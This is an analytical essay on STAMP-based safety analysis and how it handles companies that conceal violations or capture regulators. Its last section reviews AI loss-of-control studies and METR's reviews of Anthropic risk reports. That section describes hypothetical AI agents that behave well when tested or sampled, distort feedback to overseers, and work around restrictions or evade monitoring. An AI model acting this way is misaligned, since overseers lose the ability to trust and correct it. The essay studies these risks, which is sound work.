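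In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson says that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary and that people may use it to draw attention away from powerful interests. She quotes Boeing's chief executive at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, who said that accidents always involve a chain of events and that the pilots were part of it. Leveson looked beyond the pilots and asked about competition from Airbus, the FAA's resources and changes in regulation that had given Boeing more autonomy. Someone worried about regulatory capture would ask the same questions, though she called them speculation because the accident reports had not yet come out.

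These are good reasons for looking beyond individuals, but the argument that assuming good intentions encourages candour is weaker when analysts worked from existing records. Spencer relied on media accounts and public hearings, and Kwon and Leveson relied on court testimony, much of it from people facing criminal charges. The witnesses had already decided what to say, so assuming good intentions could not make them more frank. It also left the analysts with fewer explanations to consider.

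### Asking a dishonest company for better reports

An analyst who leaves deceit out of the analysis may recommend better reporting to people who falsify their reports. Six of Kwon and Leveson's recommendations call for improved feedback loops. Two of those loops run between the shipping association and the ferry's crew or managers, although the crew had supplied the false figures.

A similar problem can arise in an STPA study, before any accident. In 2023, Leveson and three colleagues reported to the US Food and Drug Administration on how American laboratories exchange data. According to a summary by MIT PSAS, people commonly misperceive the risks of health information technology, which leads to limited oversight and inadequate reporting of incidents. The researchers had interviewed fifty people across government, laboratories and industry, so this may well be part of the explanation. But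 a software supplier that fully understands the risk might also keep quiet, because a report could drive customers away. The study recommends better education, which would not persuade that supplier to report, and stronger national reporting and oversight, which might.

Recommendations that appeal to a company's own interests can run into the same difficulty. Tafur Muñoz makes such an appeal to the drilling industry in *The underestimated value of safety in achieving organizational goals*. It should persuade managers who have underestimated the cost of an accident, but it will do less to persuade those who expect to have left their jobs before one happens.

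Excluding deceit from the Sewol analysis was a choice about scope, not a requirement of STAMP. Leveson's premise allows an analysis to include deceit, since people can lie to an inspector without expecting an accident. Her slides also define an accident broadly enough to include intentional losses, which she treats as a matter of security.

The argument about candour gives a reason to expect deceit, because it assumes that people hide information from an investigator who might punish them. A regulator can punish them too, so they have a similar reason to hide information from it. Ecosyste.ms' summary of the handbook also advises companies to keep an investigation team independent of the managers whose group had the accident, and to have the team report to someone more senior. This protects the inquiry from self-interested managers without accusing any of them, and an analyst could apply the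 same caution to a company's reports.

Some investigators openly exclude misconduct. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand limits its investigation guide to unintentional error, as distinct from intentional misconduct and wilful negligence. Leveson similarly says that blame is a matter for courts. This division is sensible when somebody also studies how the deceit was possible. A court decides who is guilty, but it may never ask why an inspector was so easy to fool or why the company faced so little penalty for lying. An analyst can answer both questions without blaming anyone. Kwon and Leveson dealt well with the weakness of the load line check, but they left out the lack of a penalty for lying.

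Analysts who lack evidence of deceit can leave open whether it occurred. The Dutch Safety Board's report on Moerdijk often did not explain why people had acted as they did, and Leveson filled those gaps with questions. She asked, for example, why Shell had not fixed known design flaws after incidents at Moerdijk in 1999 and at a Chinese plant in 2011. She suggested possible reasons why the company had not learned from earlier incidents, including a poor information system, a poor investigation and a culture of denial. Her list was open-ended but did not mention deliberate withholding of information.

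Spencer could have written a question of this kind, such as "did the bank shape the figures it gave the SEC?", instead of assuming that nobody misrepresented information. She had reason to ask, because her history of the bank records that Bear Stearns paid a $38.5 million fine in 1999 over its involvement with a fraudulent brokerage. The law that created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also named fraud among the subjects to investigate. Neither fact is evidence that the bank committed fraud in 2008, but the question would have recorded what Spencer knew more accurately than the assumption did.

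### Controls that work whatever the motive

A defender of CAST can reply that a sound control should work regardless of people's motives. Spencer makes this argument about executive pay, writing that a safer financial system "should not hinge on a sudden lack of greed". If the inspectors at Incheon had weighed the Sewol's cargo themselves, they could have stopped the ferry without knowing whether the crew had miscounted or lied.

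The catalyst at Moerdijk is another example. In 2011 its manufacturer changed the production process, and the new version contained considerably more of certain chromium compounds. The manufacturer updated the safety information sheet but did not otherwise alert Shell, because the catalyst still met the agreed specification. Shell's safety managers did not notice the change in the sheet.

Leveson recommends contracts that require suppliers to report potentially critical changes, and information sheets that make changes obvious. Both would help with a careless supplier, but a secretive one could still describe a change as unimportant. Shell did not test the new catalyst in a laboratory during its 2014 risk screening. A well-designed test could have revealed a dangerous reaction whether the supplier was careless, secretive or doing what its contract required.

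Weighing cargo and testing a catalyst both let the controller measure the hazard directly. These controls are especially useful when nobody can establish the motive, which is common after an accident.

The reply is weaker when a company can see the control and adapt to it. Suppose a ferry has ten cargo bays and an inspector examines the same one before each voyage. If the crew makes honest mistakes that are equally likely in every bay, the inspector will find about a tenth of them and can multiply by ten to estimate the total. But a crew that wants to overload the ferry will put the extra cargo in the other nine bays, and the inspector will find nothing and conclude that the ferry is never overloaded.

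If the inspector instead chooses a bay at random after loading, they have a one in ten chance of finding any particular overloaded bay, whatever the reason for the overloading. The random check takes about the same effort and works against both crews. But an analyst who had assumed that mistakes were honest and evenly spread would have no reason to prefer it.

An independent check may also be difficult without the company's help, as it was with the earthquake calculations that Chubu selected for Hamaoka. Advice to "improve the regulator's feedback" is correct in such a case, but the regulator still needs a way to check the information without relying on the company.

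A well-designed check does not protect anyone if an industry persuades the government not to introduce it, as South Korea's ferry companies did with the international safety code.

The right remedy sometimes depends on the motive. A penalty for inaccurate reports can deter a company from lying, but it can also discourage an honest company from correcting a mistake, which is the danger Leveson sees in blame. A regulator could waive the penalty for mistakes that a company reports promptly and keep it for those the company hides. An analyst who treats every inaccurate report as an honest error would not think to make that distinction.

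### How far the sample reaches

Leveson supervised all five theses in this comparison, by Spencer, Kwon, Uesako, Tafur Muñoz and Rose, so the pattern in the table could be due as much to her teaching as to STAMP itself. The papers by Pereira and colleagues and by David and colleagues are some evidence against this, since they came from outside her group and also gave little space to how the company influenced or misled its regulator. But there are only two of them, and they followed the same published model.

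Most of the analysts relied heavily on public reports, and few had much access to the people involved. Even Leveson could not obtain much of the information she needed about Moerdijk after the official investigation ended. Poor access explains some of the omissions, such as the sparse account of how Bear Stearns dealt with the SEC. It does not explain the omissions in the Sewol analysis, because the false figures and documents were in the official record. It also does not explain why a 2026 paper on the 737 MAX was vague about conduct that Boeing had admitted in 2021.

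The sample also includes only cases in which the company or its industry was accused of evasion or capture, so it cannot show how often such conduct contributes to accidents in general, or how often CAST analysts overlook it.

STAMP analyses do examine regulators. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis has a section on the Dutch authorities, and her slides include a CAST diagram of a cargo aircraft crash that shows the FAA. MIT PSAS describes three CAST studies of particular losses or hazards published between September 2024 and May 2025. One examines the FAA's decisions about an offshore helicopter, and another, on a medical laboratory error, found economic pressures and insufficient regulation. The third, on suicide and substance abuse among sailors in naval shipyards, examines how the Navy controls its own ships and crews.

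The list gives only a rough idea of how often analysts study regulators. It comes from the group that develops the method, and many of its entries are hazard analyses of aircraft, trains and other machines, which may not involve a regulator. Titles and short summaries also rarely show whether an analysis gave the regulator a full table or only a box at the top of the diagram.

In a 2021 project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff who learned CAST found causes of nuclear incidents that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The project tested whether staff could learn and use the method, not whether it helped them recognise a misleading report from a power company. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same accident file, asking only one group to consider what each company stood to gain from its reports, and comparing the groups' recommendations.

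## How a control model can represent a company that responds strategically

To predict how a company will react to a new inspection policy, an analyst needs a model of how the company makes decisions. An ordinary control loop does not include one, and without it the analyst's prediction can be wrong even in a simple case.

### An inspection policy that only seems to work

Suppose a company can save $2 million a year by skipping a safeguard, and the fine for skipping it is $8 million. The regulator inspects 10% of companies each year, and its inspectors always notice an open violation. The expected fine is 10% of $8 million, or $0.8 million a year. That is less than the saving, so the company skips the safeguard.

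The regulator then raises the inspection rate to 30%. The expected fine rises to $2.4 million, which is more than the company saves. A fixed model, in which the company can only comply or violate openly, predicts that it will restore the safeguard. But the company can also spend $0.6 million a year to hide the violation well enough to halve the chance that an inspector finds it. The expected fine falls to $1.2 million and the total cost is $1.8 million, so the company keeps skipping the safeguard and pays to hide it.

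| Chance of inspection | Cost of violating openly | Cost of violating and concealing | Cost of complying (the lost saving) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8m | $1.0m | $2.0m | Violate openly |
| 20% | $1.6m | $1.4m | $2.0m | Conceal |
| 30% | $2.4m | $1.8m | $2.0m | Conceal |
| 40% | $3.2m | $2.2m | $2.0m | Comply |

With these figures, concealment is cheaper than open violation when the chance of inspection is above 15%, and compliance is cheapest only above 35%. In the fixed model, the company switches to compliance at 25%.

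All the companies still skip the safeguard, so the hazard is the same as before, but the regulator may think that its new policy is working. Suppose it oversees 100 such companies. In the first year, it inspects ten and finds ten violations. After the change, it inspects thirty and finds fifteen on average. The share of inspections that find a violation falls from 100% to 50%, as it would if half the companies had started to comply. If the regulator took the lower figure as a success and went back to inspecting 10% of companies, they would stop paying for concealment, and every inspection would find a violation again.

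The example assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about its expected costs. A real company may also worry about its reputation or an accident. At the 30% inspection rate, concealment saves only $0.2 million compared with complying. The company would comply if it believed that skipping the safeguard raised its expected losses from accidents by more than that. A better hazard analysis could therefore change a self-interested company's decision, if the company would have to pay for the accident.

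### What to add to the control loop

The ordinary control loop between a regulator and a company leaves out the company's goals, its model of the regulator, its choice of what to report, and its influence on rules, budgets and appointments. STAMP can represent most of these because a company in STAMP is both a controller and a controlled process.

| Addition | In the example | Where STAMP can record it | What needs a separate model of behaviour |
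|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Keep as much of the $2.0m as possible | The company's goals as a controller | How the company weighs money against safety |
| Model of the regulator | A 30% chance of inspection and an $8m fine | The company's process model | How its beliefs change when policy changes |
| Choice of what to report | Hide the missing safeguard | The company's control actions | When hiding it becomes worthwhile |
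| Influence on rules, budgets and appointments | Lobby for fewer inspections | Upward arrows to whoever makes each decision | How much the company will spend, and with what effect |

An analyst can list a company's profit goal alongside the safety constraint it must enforce, so that readers see where the two conflict. Readers cannot tell from the constraint alone why a company would spend $0.6 million on hiding a violation. Leveson calls a drug company's pursuit of profit legitimate and reasonable, but warns that it will not necessarily produce safe and effective drugs.

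To represent the company's model of the regulator, an analyst needs a second control loop in addition to the one through which the company controls its plant. In this second loop, the company tries to influence the regulator through reports and lobbying, and learns how the regulator behaves from its inspections and rulings. The analyst can draw this loop even though the company has far less power over the regulator than over its plant.

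An analyst who treats a company's reports as control actions can apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to them. The company may fail to report a missing safeguard, falsely report that it is in place, report the problem too late, or stop monitoring too soon. Uesako's study of Japan's new nuclear regulator did not analyze a power company's routine reports this way.

An STPA study of NASA shows that the existing notation can record how people respond to a control. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority to separate safety decisions from the management of the shuttle programme. Leveson describes how an MIT group looked for ways the new authority could fail. The group warned that outside pressure could weaken the authority's standards and that slow approvals could lead engineers to bypass the approvers, but it did not estimate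 how slow approvals would have to be for that to happen. It listed about 250 risks, including all of the roughly 100 in NASA's own review, though NASA may have considered some of the others and discarded them.

Such an estimate requires a decision rule, or control algorithm, and Leveson recognises that people change theirs. In an example she borrows from her colleague John Thomas, a simple cruise control adjusts a car's throttle by a fixed formula, whereas a human driver may change methods as the road, the driver's goals or their motivation changes. In the inspection example, the company's algorithm is to violate openly when the chance of inspection is below 15%, conceal between 15% and 35%, and comply above that. An analyst can write this rule into a STAMP diagram but cannot derive it from the diagram, because it comes from the costs and the assumption that the company picks the cheapest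 option.

### STPA-Sec and deliberate causes

Engineers have usually treated safety, which aims to prevent accidents that well-meaning people cause, as a separate field from security, which aims to stop people who intend harm. STPA-Sec extends STPA to cover both. The analyst identifies the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions in the same way as for safety, and in the last step looks for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each unsafe control action.

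Accidental and deliberate causes are analyzed together because both can produce the same unsafe action. For example, a pilot may mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and fire on it because a radio failed or because someone deliberately sent a false signal.

In the inspection example, the unsafe control action is that the regulator does not order the company to restore the safeguard. This could happen because an inspector overlooks the problem, the company's records are out of date, or the company is hiding the violation. An analyst using ordinary STPA could include concealment but might stop after the first two causes. STPA-Sec requires the analyst to look for concealment. That requirement would have been useful in the Sewol analysis, which excluded intentional illegal acts.

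However, STPA-Sec does not show when a company would choose concealment. An analyst would list concealment as a possible cause at both the 10% and 30% inspection rates, although it benefits the company only at 30%. The regulator could not tell from the list that more inspections could lead companies to start hiding violations.

The method also puts more effort into removing a system's weaknesses than into studying possible attackers, because defenders have little control over attackers. That makes sense for a hacker in another country, but a regulator can change a company's incentives because it has some control over inspections and perhaps over fines. At the 30% inspection rate, raising the fine from $8 million to $9.4 million would make concealment cost $2.01 million, and the company would then comply even if inspectors became no better at finding hidden violations. An analyst who treated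 the company's incentives as beyond anyone's control would miss this remedy.

An analyst looking for attacks may also overlook lobbying, such as a company legally asking a legislature to cut the inspection budget. STPA-Sec's category of intentional actions is broad enough to include lobbying, but the analyst's control model must show the legislature and its control over the budget.

Unlike the cost model, STPA-Sec doesn't require figures that a regulator may be unable to get. If concealment cost $1.0 million instead of $0.6 million, its total cost at the 30% rate would be $2.2 million, and the company would comply. The cost model's prediction therefore depends on a number that the company knows better than the regulator does. An analyst using STPA-Sec would list concealment at either cost. The two approaches work well together because STPA-Sec identifies the options and the cost model suggests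 when the company might use them.

### Feedback loops in the Vioxx study

Vioxx was a painkiller that the drug company Merck withdrew in September 2004, five years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. A trial had found that long-term users were nearly twice as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients who took a placebo. According to Leveson, a study by the FDA scientist David Graham associated the drug with more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths. *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (Couturier, 2010) combined a control structure with system dynamics, a way of modelling how a system changes over time. *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, by Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, describes the models and their main results.

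Leveson's account of the Vioxx case treats reporting as an action by the company. She lists the unsafe control actions Merck was accused of, including inaccurate reports of trial results to the FDA, misleading marketing and ghostwritten journal articles. In one trial, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, but the published data included only 17. Merck argued that the other three heart attacks happened after the trial ended and that it did not have to report them. It told the FDA about them in October 2000. An analyst can record this as a choice about what to report without deciding whether Merck meant to mislead anyone.

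A system dynamics diagram shows how a change in one quantity affects others, and how those effects may feed back to the first. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. More prescriptions for a drug, for example, bring the company more money for marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. A balancing loop counteracts the change. More prescriptions also lead doctors to see more side effects, which should make them prescribe the drug less. With Vioxx, doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone recognised the first severe side effects, so the balancing loop acted too late.

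Other loops connect the company to its regulator. A company that expects high earnings from a drug has more reason to resist a recall or a stronger warning. If it succeeds, its expected earnings rise, and so does its reason to keep resisting. Merck had a strong incentive to resist, because Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11% of its revenue.

The study also traces influence through the FDA's budget. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards reviews of new drugs, and the FDA agrees to meet targets for review speed. Leveson reports that the fees paid for a 77% increase in review staff between 1993 and 2002. By 2004 the fees supplied more than half the funding of the FDA's drug centre. Leveson and colleagues argue that this funding gave the Office of New Drugs, which reviews applications, a reason to keep profitable drugs on the market. Pressure for recalls came from a separate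 office that monitors drugs after approval.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power, including authority to require further safety studies and to change a drug's label without the manufacturer's approval. Based on the model, most of the changes seemed likely to help. But Congress also raised the fees drug companies pay and directed about a tenth of them to monitoring drugs after approval. The monitoring office needed the money, but Leveson and colleagues warn that it could come to feel dependent on the industry too. The fees would then help the office find dangerous drugs while making it less willing to act against them.

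This treats industry influence more fully than a context entry such as "political pressure" does, because it identifies a route for the influence and a way to change it. It also shows that an analyst can study self-interest while assuming good intentions. Leveson and colleagues write that they "do not assume that anyone is malevolent", but they model each group as pursuing its own goals within the incentives it faces.

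The evidence for the size of these effects is weaker. Much of the data was proprietary, kept secret because of lawsuits or nonexistent, so Leveson and colleagues could check only parts of the model against numbers and used the whole model qualitatively. The experts who reviewed it came from drug companies, the industry's trade association, the FDA, health care and universities. They knew the system well, but some had an interest in how the model portrayed them. The study gives good reason to worry about fees, but it does not establish that fees delayed any decision about Vioxx.

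Some of the pressure to keep a drug available also serves patients, who may suffer if they lose a drug that works. The study counts a lack of effective treatment as a hazard, and its model therefore includes pressure from patients and doctors as well as from companies. An analyst would need to keep these sources separate, because a rule that protected the FDA from all pressure could also stop it from hearing about patients who needed the drug.

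The inspection example could have similar loops. When inspectors find more violations, the regulator inspects more often, which should reduce violations. The company weakens this balancing loop when it hides violations from the regulator. A reinforcing loop forms if the company also spends some of its savings on lobbying for fewer inspections, because violating then becomes cheaper and leaves it more money for lobbying.

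But a diagram without numbers cannot show whether raising the inspection rate increases the number of violations found, because more inspections also encourage more concealment. With the example's figures, the number found rises from ten to fifteen, although each inspection is half as likely to find one. A numerical system dynamics model could reproduce this if the analyst gave it the company's decision rule. It would then also show how the company's choices and the regulator's policy affect each other from year to year, which STPA-Sec does not do.

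Analysts still combine STAMP with system dynamics. In a 2025 thesis on MIT PSAS's list, Braden Brower studied suicide and substance abuse in naval shipyards and found reinforcing loops driven by shortages of staff and money. The case involves no outside regulator, so it does not test how well the combined method represents a company that evades one.

### A regulator inside the system it regulates

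The political scientist Laurent Dobuzinskis raised a more basic objection to using control theory for public policy. According to Spencer, Dobuzinskis distinguished control from regulation in their engineering senses. Control comes from an identifiable device outside the thing it controls, such as a thermostat, while regulation, or "dynamic regulation", consists of interactions within a system that bring it to certain states. Dobuzinskis thought the control view had some use but wanted other ways of understanding policy. He added that individuals and extraordinary events almost always affect the outcome.

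A government regulator stands outside the company and has legal power to inspect and punish it. But the regulator also belongs to the same political and economic system as the company, which can use that system to influence the regulator's rules, funding and leadership.

The inspection example shows how stronger enforcement can increase the company's incentive to use that influence. At a 40% inspection rate, the company complies and gives up $2.0 million a year. At 10%, it would violate openly at an expected cost of $0.8 million. Getting the rate cut from 40% to 10% would therefore be worth $1.2 million a year to the company, compared with $1.0 million for a cut from 30% to 10%. An analyst who predicted that a 40% rate would secure compliance would also need to consider whether the rate would last.

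Spencer replies that STAMP, which did not exist when Dobuzinskis considered such models, includes controls built into components and requires analysts to examine the assumptions behind each control loop. This answers the claim that a control model must have a separate controlling device, but it does not fully address the problem of a regulator that the company can influence. The analyst also has to draw that influence and model its effects, as Couturier did with the FDA's budget.

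In her thesis, Spencer quotes the finance scholar Andrew Lo, who wrote that regulators' controls were "no match for the more adaptive strategies" of private financial institutions. Leveson cites Rasmussen's experience in nuclear safety, where people adapted to local improvements in unexpected ways that cancelled out the benefits. Both observations support Dobuzinskis's concern about treating a regulator as an outside device with a fixed response. But they are also reasons to model adaptation, which analysts can do without giving up the idea of control.

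### Checking a control before relying on it

An analyst who lacks the data to calculate a company's best response can still check whether a proposed control depends on the company's cooperation.

For each piece of feedback, the analyst can write down who produces it and who could change, delay or withhold it. The regulator needs at least one important measurement that the company cannot change. In the Vioxx case, FDA scientists could not rely on the agency's own database of reported side effects. They turned to records that the drug's maker, Merck, did not control, which covered 1.4 million members of the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. They found that patients on Vioxx were more likely to have a heart attack or sudden cardiac death than those on its main rival, Celebrex.

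Independent data may still not reach the people who need it. Graham told a congressional committee that the FDA had tried to block publication of the findings, and provided emails in which superiors suggested softening the conclusions. The analyst should therefore trace what happens to the data after the regulator receives it, and check whether a manager who dislikes a result can block it.

In the inspection example, the regulator could make six of its thirty inspections thorough enough to find any hidden violation. It would choose these at random, and companies would not know which kind to expect. If all the companies were concealing violations, the six thorough inspections would find six, while the other 24 would find about twelve. If half the companies were really complying, the thorough inspections would find about three. Comparing the two kinds of inspection would therefore let the regulator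 distinguish concealment from compliance, which it could not do from the overall 50% figure.

The thorough inspections would also raise the average chance of finding a hidden violation from 50% to 60%. The expected fine would rise to $1.44 million and the total cost of concealment to $2.04 million, so the company would comply. The margin is small, and a real regulator would want a larger one because it could not know the company's costs exactly.

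The analyst should also test each measure by looking for the cheapest way a company could improve it without making anything safer. The Sewol's crew found such a way when they pumped out ballast to pass the load line check. These are some other possibilities:

| Measure | How a company could improve it without reducing the hazard | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found per inspection | Hide violations | Thorough inspections at random |
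| Harmful effects that a company reports | Avoid studies that might find harm | Power to require studies |
| Share of published studies that favour a drug | Publish favourable results and withhold others | A public record of every trial, from its start |

The second row comes from a weakness that Leveson and colleagues identified in drug regulation. Companies must tell the FDA about every adverse event they learn of, which gives them a reason not to run a study that might uncover more. A company can therefore follow the reporting rule and still keep the regulator, and itself, ignorant. In 2000 the FDA recommended that Merck do an animal study of Vioxx's effects on the heart, but nobody did it. In 2007 Congress granted the power to require studies, which addresses this response more directly than a higher penalty for failing to report would.

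An analyst also needs to check how a company could get around each remedy. A company might learn to recognise thorough inspections, or design a required study so that it is unlikely to find harm. To prevent the latter, the regulator would need some control over the study's design as well as the power to demand the study. An analyst cannot foresee every trick, but people who have worked in the industry could try to find ways around a measure before the regulator adopts it.

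Finally, the analyst should check how a company could affect the regulator's rules, budget and appointments. This includes checking whether the rules let the regulator act without the company's consent. Until 2007, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with manufacturers, so a company could delay a warning about its own drug.

The analyst can ask whether ruling against a company would reduce the regulator's budget. Leveson and colleagues suggest paying for drug safety monitoring from general taxation instead of industry fees. The regulator would then no longer depend directly on companies for this money, but Congress would control the budget, and companies lobby Congress too. A compulsory charge that did not depend on the regulator's decisions might be safer than a fee tied to products on the market or a budget that Congress could cut each year.

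Leveson and colleagues also support making the monitoring office independent, so that it could act on a dangerous drug without the agreement of the office that had approved it. They favour a fixed six-year term for the head of the FDA, mainly to give the agency stable leadership. An expert committee had recommended this term, but Congress left it out of the 2007 law. A fixed term might also make it harder to remove a commissioner for enforcing the rules, though companies could still try to influence who got the job.

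## AI developers and AI systems in recent STAMP analyses

A STAMP analysis of AI can include a strategic process at two levels. An AI developer reports to regulators and outside reviewers, and can choose what to tell them or press for different rules. The developer also oversees an AI system, which may behave differently when someone is checking it. Four recent studies differ in how much of this behavior they represent.

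### Algorithms in health care and welfare

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, examined 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They found seven recurring kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. Deaths, injuries and property damage were the most common losses, but people also lost freedom, income or benefits. The database probably would not include an incident that a developer had concealed.

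They then used CAST to analyse a health system's algorithm, which scored patients to decide who should enter a programme of extra care. Its developers had trained it on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went forward for evaluation. But some groups use less medical care than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

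The control structure contains administrators, engineers, doctors, the algorithm and patients, but no regulator. The analysis attributes the engineers' choice of costs as a measure to their limited knowledge of the medical and social context, the lack of a better measure, and missing feedback. Nothing in the case suggests that they hid anything. However, the administrators had approved a "black-box" model, and the analysis does not address whether its developer could have told them more or had a commercial reason not to.

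Like the Sewol's load line, the score measured the wrong quantity. But nobody was exploiting the error, and the algorithm did not change its scores when someone audited it. The recommendations, which include predicting a better measure of health and publishing anonymised results, suit such a system.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, drew a much taller control structure. They studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that the city uses, and in particular its entry for Avola. This software applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. In workshops, municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations marked up a draft map of the system. The researchers combined six of these maps into one structure, which runs from the national parliament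 down through the city council to caseworkers and citizens.

They used the map for an STPA analysis with four loss scenarios:

- A caseworker trusts a wrong recommendation and denies someone benefits.
- The city handles complaints one at a time and misses a systematic error.
- An ombudsman cannot find out how the software implements the law.
- Civil society groups cannot get enough evidence to bring a court case.

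The last two scenarios depend on what the city discloses. According to the register, the city had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the register did not include the findings. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. The answer to the form's question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

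The study treats what goes into a register as a political choice, which comes closer to representing strategic disclosure than most of the accident analyses did. It attributes the gaps mainly to a lack of money and expertise, and cautions critics against calling such efforts disingenuous. The city's openness with the researchers partly supports that charitable view.

The private contractor that developed Avola gets less attention. The researchers did not interview it, because their subject was the register, and participants from civil society could not tell which body held the contractor accountable. The study describes how ombudsmen and campaigners can press politicians to change the rules, but does not cover whether the contractor does too. Avola itself follows fixed rules and does not react to being checked.

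### Two studies of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, classify the ways this could happen. Their control structure is a single loop in which a human controller, such as an employee of an AI service provider, oversees a system that contains an AI. They list how an AI's characteristics could make each part of the loop fail. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the last step of STPA.

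The framework clearly represents an AI that responds to oversight. The AI may have its own model of its controller, behave well in tests because it recognises them, or distort the feedback its controller receives. As a trial, Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in online chats. In one scenario, the agent responds to staff sampling its outputs, so the sampled outputs are better than its work as a whole and staff see no reason to correct it. The trial suggests that the list is usable, but it is weak evidence that the list would find real problems, because the case is hypothetical and the list's designers chose it.

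Barrett and colleagues exclude regulators from their analysis, along with people who deliberately subvert controls. They recognise that a company may be unwilling to shut down an AI it depends on, and that powerful investors may resist limits on the AI, but they list both as reasons why the human controller's decisions might be inadequate. Their diagram includes only the loop in which people control the AI, so it could not show a company misleading its regulator.

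Barrett and colleagues argue for STPA partly because it already deals with people, who can also be deceptive. They compare controlling a very capable AI to a chief executive's control of an organisation of thousands. The accident analyses give this argument less support than one might expect. Kwon and Leveson, for example, knew that the Sewol's crew had given false figures, but they excluded deliberate illegal acts from their causal analysis. STPA can represent deception, but its record with human organisations is not good evidence that analysts will look for it. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI's speed and the scale on which it could deceive may make AI a different problem.

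Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, put the developer inside the analysis. They model a generic company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, based on public documents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In their STPA control structure, a safety and security team and the software engineers oversee the agent, which changes the company's code. They combine STPA with two other methods, each of which found a different kind of weakness:

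- **STECA** checks a planned control structure for gaps. It found about 50, including four tasks for which the public documents named nobody. These were maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents did name an executive who could allow a model's internal use before a full audit.
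- **STPA** found that an order to stop the agent could be correct but too late, because monitoring or internal approval took time. Staff might also hesitate because stopping it would be costly for them.
- **FRAM** examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. It suggested that several controls could weaken together, as staff grant more exceptions and remove alarms that never find anything. This is similar to Rasmussen's migration.

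Carlucci and colleagues treat gaps in the public record as findings, though they allow that a task with no publicly named owner may have one inside the company. This is fairer than assuming either honesty or concealment, and Spencer could have handled Bear Stearns' reports the same way. But Carlucci and colleagues do not ask what a developer might gain from leaving something out. Their list of unacceptable losses is written from the company's point of view and includes lost reputation, revenue and legal standing, but not a misled regulator. A company using this list could see a candid safety report as a threat to its reputation.

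Their methods also differ in how they represent the agent. The STPA scenarios include misleading feedback and an agent that works around a restriction. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say an agent that adapts to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

| Study | Highest controller | The developer's choices about disclosure and rules | The AI's response to oversight |
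|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Schulker | Health system administrators | Not represented | None |
| de Troya and colleagues | National parliament | The city's disclosure is a political choice; the contractor's choices are missing | None |
| Barrett and colleagues | Human overseer | Resistance to limits weakens the overseer's decisions; disclosure is missing | Yes, including distorted feedback |
| Carlucci and colleagues | The company's safety and security team | Gaps in public documents, without a motive; lobbying is missing | Yes in STPA, no in FRAM |

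The two studies of loss of control represent a deceptive AI more readily than a deceptive developer. One likely reason is that AI safety researchers already write a great deal about deceptive models, while safety engineers have learned to be wary of accusing people. But regulators learn about most AI systems from the companies that make them, so a study that omits the developer's choices omits much of what determines the regulator's process model.

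### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It published one version of the report and kept a fuller one for internal use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

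Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In STAMP terms, Anthropic's choice about disclosure gave two overseers, METR and readers of the public report, different process models of the same controls.

Anthropic supplied the unfavourable examples, so this is not evidence that it was trying to mislead METR. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi thought Anthropic had disclosed much that it did not have to.

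METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could not have noticed a problem that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic did not employ them, which made them more independent than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA, but they depended on Anthropic for almost everything they knew about its internal controls.

METR already had some private access in March, when it reviewed an earlier risk report. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. By November, METR had wider access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's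 early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The public could see less of the reasoning behind this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but outsiders lacked the information either way, as they did with Citichem's secrecy about its chemicals.

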